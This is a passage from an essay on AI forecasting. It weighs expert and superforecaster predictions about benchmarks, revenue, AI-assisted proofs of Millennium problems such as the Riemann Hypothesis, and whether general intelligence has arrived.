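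The forecasters' biggest error was underestimating revenue, an exception to the pattern of forecasters expecting too much outside the laboratory. Part of the error came from an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI in the survey. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which was at the high end of the growth many of them expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

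Few of the questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have been settled so far. One question concerns METR's "time horizon", the length of software task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the spring of 2026, the best model could complete tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Asked what that figure would be by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The forecasts could still prove right, but they left only about 20 minutes of progress for the rest of the year.

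The panel used past failure in its forecast about the Millennium problems. It put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 at about 20%. Mayland reasoned that the seven problems had been open for about a hundred years on average and that mathematicians had solved only one. That is one solution in about 700 years, adding together the time each problem had been open. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the other six would be solved in the five years to 2030, with or without AI, was about 4%, so the panel's forecast was already well above the base rate.

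Mayland himself went to 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. OpenAI announced its proof about 20 months later. Hassabis had an interest in sounding optimistic, and the solution came from a rival, but he guessed the timing better than most neutral forecasters did.

Nobody can score the panel's 20% forecast yet, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. If a journal takes until 2029 to publish a proof, the answer for 2030 will be "no", and the forecasters who said 20% will look well calibrated. A forecast for a much nearer date has done worse. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026.

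Some sceptics have accepted defeat without waiting for formal rules. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

### Which way to correct a forecast

The founders of AI expected general intelligence much too soon, which is a reason to discount forecasts that it is near. But test scores rose faster than recent forecasters expected, and that is a reason to give those forecasts more weight. Someone who remembers only one of these records will adjust forecasts in the wrong direction about half the time.

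Suppose an expert gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. If such forecasts are usually too optimistic, a listener might halve the odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. If they are usually too pessimistic, the listener might double the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The size of either correction is a guess, but the direction should come from the record of similar forecasts.

It is hard to say which past forecasts are most like a prediction of AGI. The founders' predictions had the same subject, but were based on a handful of small programs, with no series of test results to extrapolate. The recent test forecasts were also about what a computer can do, but each covered one narrow ability a few years ahead. If AGI has to replace workers, as in the survey questions about occupations, radiology and driverless cars are the closest comparison, and they suggest a long delay between passing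 a test and doing the whole job. If it only has to be *able* to do the work, slow regulators and car factories are irrelevant, but the unreliability that delayed driverless cars still matters.

The records also cover much shorter periods than the forecasts people want to correct. The forecasts that superforecasters got wrong in 2022 were about the next three years. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the short-run accuracy of participants in that year's tournament and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. So the specialists' better forecasts of AI test results are only a weak reason to prefer their views about the distant future.

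In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would have said 5%. The specialists did better on the four AI tests. If that counts as one surprise, this person should now trust them three times as much as the superforecasters and say about 7%. If it counts as four separate surprises, the ratio is 65 and the estimate is almost 9%. The past errors don't justify going far above 9%. That would take evidence that both groups are underestimating the chance of AGI, as they underestimated progress on the tests.

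The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This supports a somewhat earlier date for AGI, but only if progress on tests determines when AGI arrives.

### What a proof says about general intelligence

Researchers have often expected that solving a famously hard problem would require general intelligence. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse to play because it was bored. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, were just as narrow. Judging from these cases, a solution to the next hard problem should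 hardly change anyone's estimate of when general intelligence will arrive.

The mathematics of 2026 is somewhat different because it came from models that can do many other things. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes improving AI itself, since a researcher can test whether a modified model does better. He adds that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI companies picked it afterwards because it suited their models. He also says that one week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

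His argument depends on two steps that the proof doesn't establish. The first is that AI research is easy enough to test. Measuring a model's score on a benchmark is quick, but finding out whether an idea helps in the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing, and there is no agreed measure for some important qualities, such as good judgement. The second is that improving AI in testable ways would also produce the abilities that no one can test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that it wouldn't, and that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan as it would a proof, and people find out only once whether the plan was good.

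Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct solution on each independent attempt. If it makes 500 attempts and a perfect checker picks out any that work, its chance of success is 99%. Without a checker, it has to pick one of the 500 answers itself, and if it can't tell good ones from bad ones, its chance is still 1%. More computing therefore helps only when the answers can be checked. Real models have some ability to judge their own work, and training on checkable problems may improve it, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example. But it explains how AI could advance from school contests to the Riemann Hypothesis in about 16 months while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

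The Riemann proof is also uncertain evidence about creativity. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between distant areas. If he was right, Claude and Alpöge must have come up with something of the kind that Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs lack. But Tao may have been wrong about this problem, and a huge search through known methods may have been enough. Mathematicians can't yet tell which, because the proof is so long and rough.

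### Whether AGI is still unsolved

People who expect AGI soon complain that sceptics keep redefining the problem. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess once counted as a sign of intelligence, then Go did, then writing a good essay, and people stopped seeing each one that way soon after computers mastered it.

Some of this is reasonable. Hofstadter proposed chess as a sign of general intelligence, and he learned that it was an unreliable one when a machine without general intelligence won. Giving up an unreliable test is different from changing the goal. A sceptic is moving the goalposts only if they accepted a task as sufficient for AGI beforehand and rejected it once a machine succeeded. Under the broad definition of AGI, neither chess nor mathematics was ever sufficient, however hard they were.

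The standard for AGI has also dropped. Cowen was willing to call o3 AGI, although it could not do most office jobs unaided, and some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed. If "AGI" comes to mean a system with very wide knowledge and superhuman skill at some things, then it has arrived, and the argument from past failure is about a problem that researchers have already solved.

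People who deny that today's systems are AGI can point out that the systems' greatest successes depended on human work and expensive computing. Alpöge picked the line of attack on the Riemann Hypothesis, and the Yang–Mills proof built on forty-year-old work by a human. OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, which matters for definitions such as HLMI that require machines to be cheaper than people. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 for an AI system, "operating independently", to solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The question had only 17 forecasters, but its condition is sensible, and Alpöge's proof might not meet it.

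Human mathematicians also build on earlier work and take advice about which approach to try, so an AI system's need for some help is weak evidence against general intelligence. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of the results OpenAI released in October came from one agent answering one prompt, which further weakens the objection that humans steered the systems. Better evidence is what the systems can't yet do in ordinary work, such as learning a job as they go and noticing their own mistakes. Under the broad definition, AGI has not arrived if there is even one common occupation that AI can't do, no matter how many theorems it has proved.

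There is no agreed test for whether general intelligence has arrived. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on Nick Bostrom's judgment, and the Forecasting Research Institute's newer question relies on a majority of its panel. The newer question's definition does at least cover whole occupations, which involve far more than scoring well on a test. In radiology, for example, a program may find tumours better than most radiologists and still do only a small part of their job.
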